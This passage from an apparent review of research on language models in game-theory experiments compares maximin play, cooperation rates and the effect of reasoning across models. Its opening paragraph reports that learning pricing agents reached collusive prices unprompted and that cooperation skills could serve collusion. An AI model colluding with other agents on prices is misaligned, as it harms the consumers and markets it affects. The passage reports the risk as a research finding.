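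Pricing programs can reach such an outcome without discussing it. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which agents that learned prices by trial and error came to charge collusive prices without being programmed to. Those agents weren't language models and didn't need to reason about what a rival was thinking. High prices are therefore weak evidence of sophisticated reasoning, but a model that is good at sustaining cooperation could also sustain collusion. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents collude.

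### Does any model play maximin?

Models' choices look most like maximin play in Chicken, where a maximin player always yields. In Affonso's study, 20 of the 25 models took the risky option less than 9 per cent of the time in games of this kind, which included a version with a larger penalty for crashing.

Models' frequent yielding is also surprising if they expect their opponents to behave as they do. With the payoffs from the earlier version of Chicken, holding course against an opponent that yields 91 per cent of the time has an expected payoff of about 3.6, compared with 2.8 for yielding. A player that knew how other models behave and maximised its expected payoff would usually hold course.

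But most of these models can't be following maximin in every game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the worst result of cooperating is 0 and the worst of defecting is 1, so maximin requires defection, as it does in most of Affonso's cooperation games. Ten of the 25 models cooperated at least 48 per cent of the time in those games. Since only five models took risks more often in Chicken, at least five others must have almost always yielded in Chicken but often cooperated in the cooperation games. A dislike of crashes, or a habit of choosing whatever looks considerate, fits this combination better than maximin does.

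Models that always defect, such as GPT-5 Nano, are harder to classify, because every rule that respects payoffs recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt, in which maximin picks the hare, is more informative. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to settle on the stag in *CoopEval*. Fable 5's refusal to check in Malenfant's similar game also fits maximin, but an agent maximising its expected payoff would also refuse if it thought its partner was less than 90 per cent likely to check.

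Some models fail to play maximin even in zero-sum games, where it has the strongest justification. One such game is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The maximin strategy is to choose each side at random with equal probability. The larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested chose each side about half the time, but often by alternating, which an attentive opponent could exploit in every round. One player gained as much as 64 points over 50 rounds this way. Some players lost every round without changing their pattern, so they were neither playing maximin nor learning from earlier rounds.

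### Has stronger reasoning improved joint outcomes?

Whether better reasoning helps the players depends mostly on whether they can rely on each other. It does the clearest harm in one-shot dilemmas, where newer models defect and everyone gets less. Some of the older GPT-4o's cooperation came from confusion, though. In some cases it recognised that one move was always better, then picked a move at random to "stay unpredictable". Such errors can raise everyone's payoff, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with mistakes.

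Reasoning before answering had a similar effect on Llama-3-70B. It cooperated in every round of the named prisoner's dilemma when it answered directly but almost always defected when it reasoned step by step, so each player's payoff fell from 3 points a round to about 1. However, the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so the model may have reasoned towards an answer it had already been given. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested prompts without that statement only when the model answered directly.

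Affonso's study includes three comparisons between a standard model and a reasoning counterpart. Reasoning raised the score for strategic depth in all three but barely changed cooperation.

| Standard model | Reasoning counterpart | Cooperation, standard | Cooperation, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same model, thinking on | 40% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model, thinking on | 29% | 27% |
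| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 37% |

Stronger models have a clear advantage when they can make binding agreements. With a mediator available, GPT-4o obtained 24 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash obtained 85 and 87 per cent. GPT-4o often proposed mediators that couldn't support cooperation, and it didn't consistently accept good ones. Better reasoning therefore makes models more reliable partners when an agreement gives them an incentive to cooperate, but less generous in a single encounter without that incentive.
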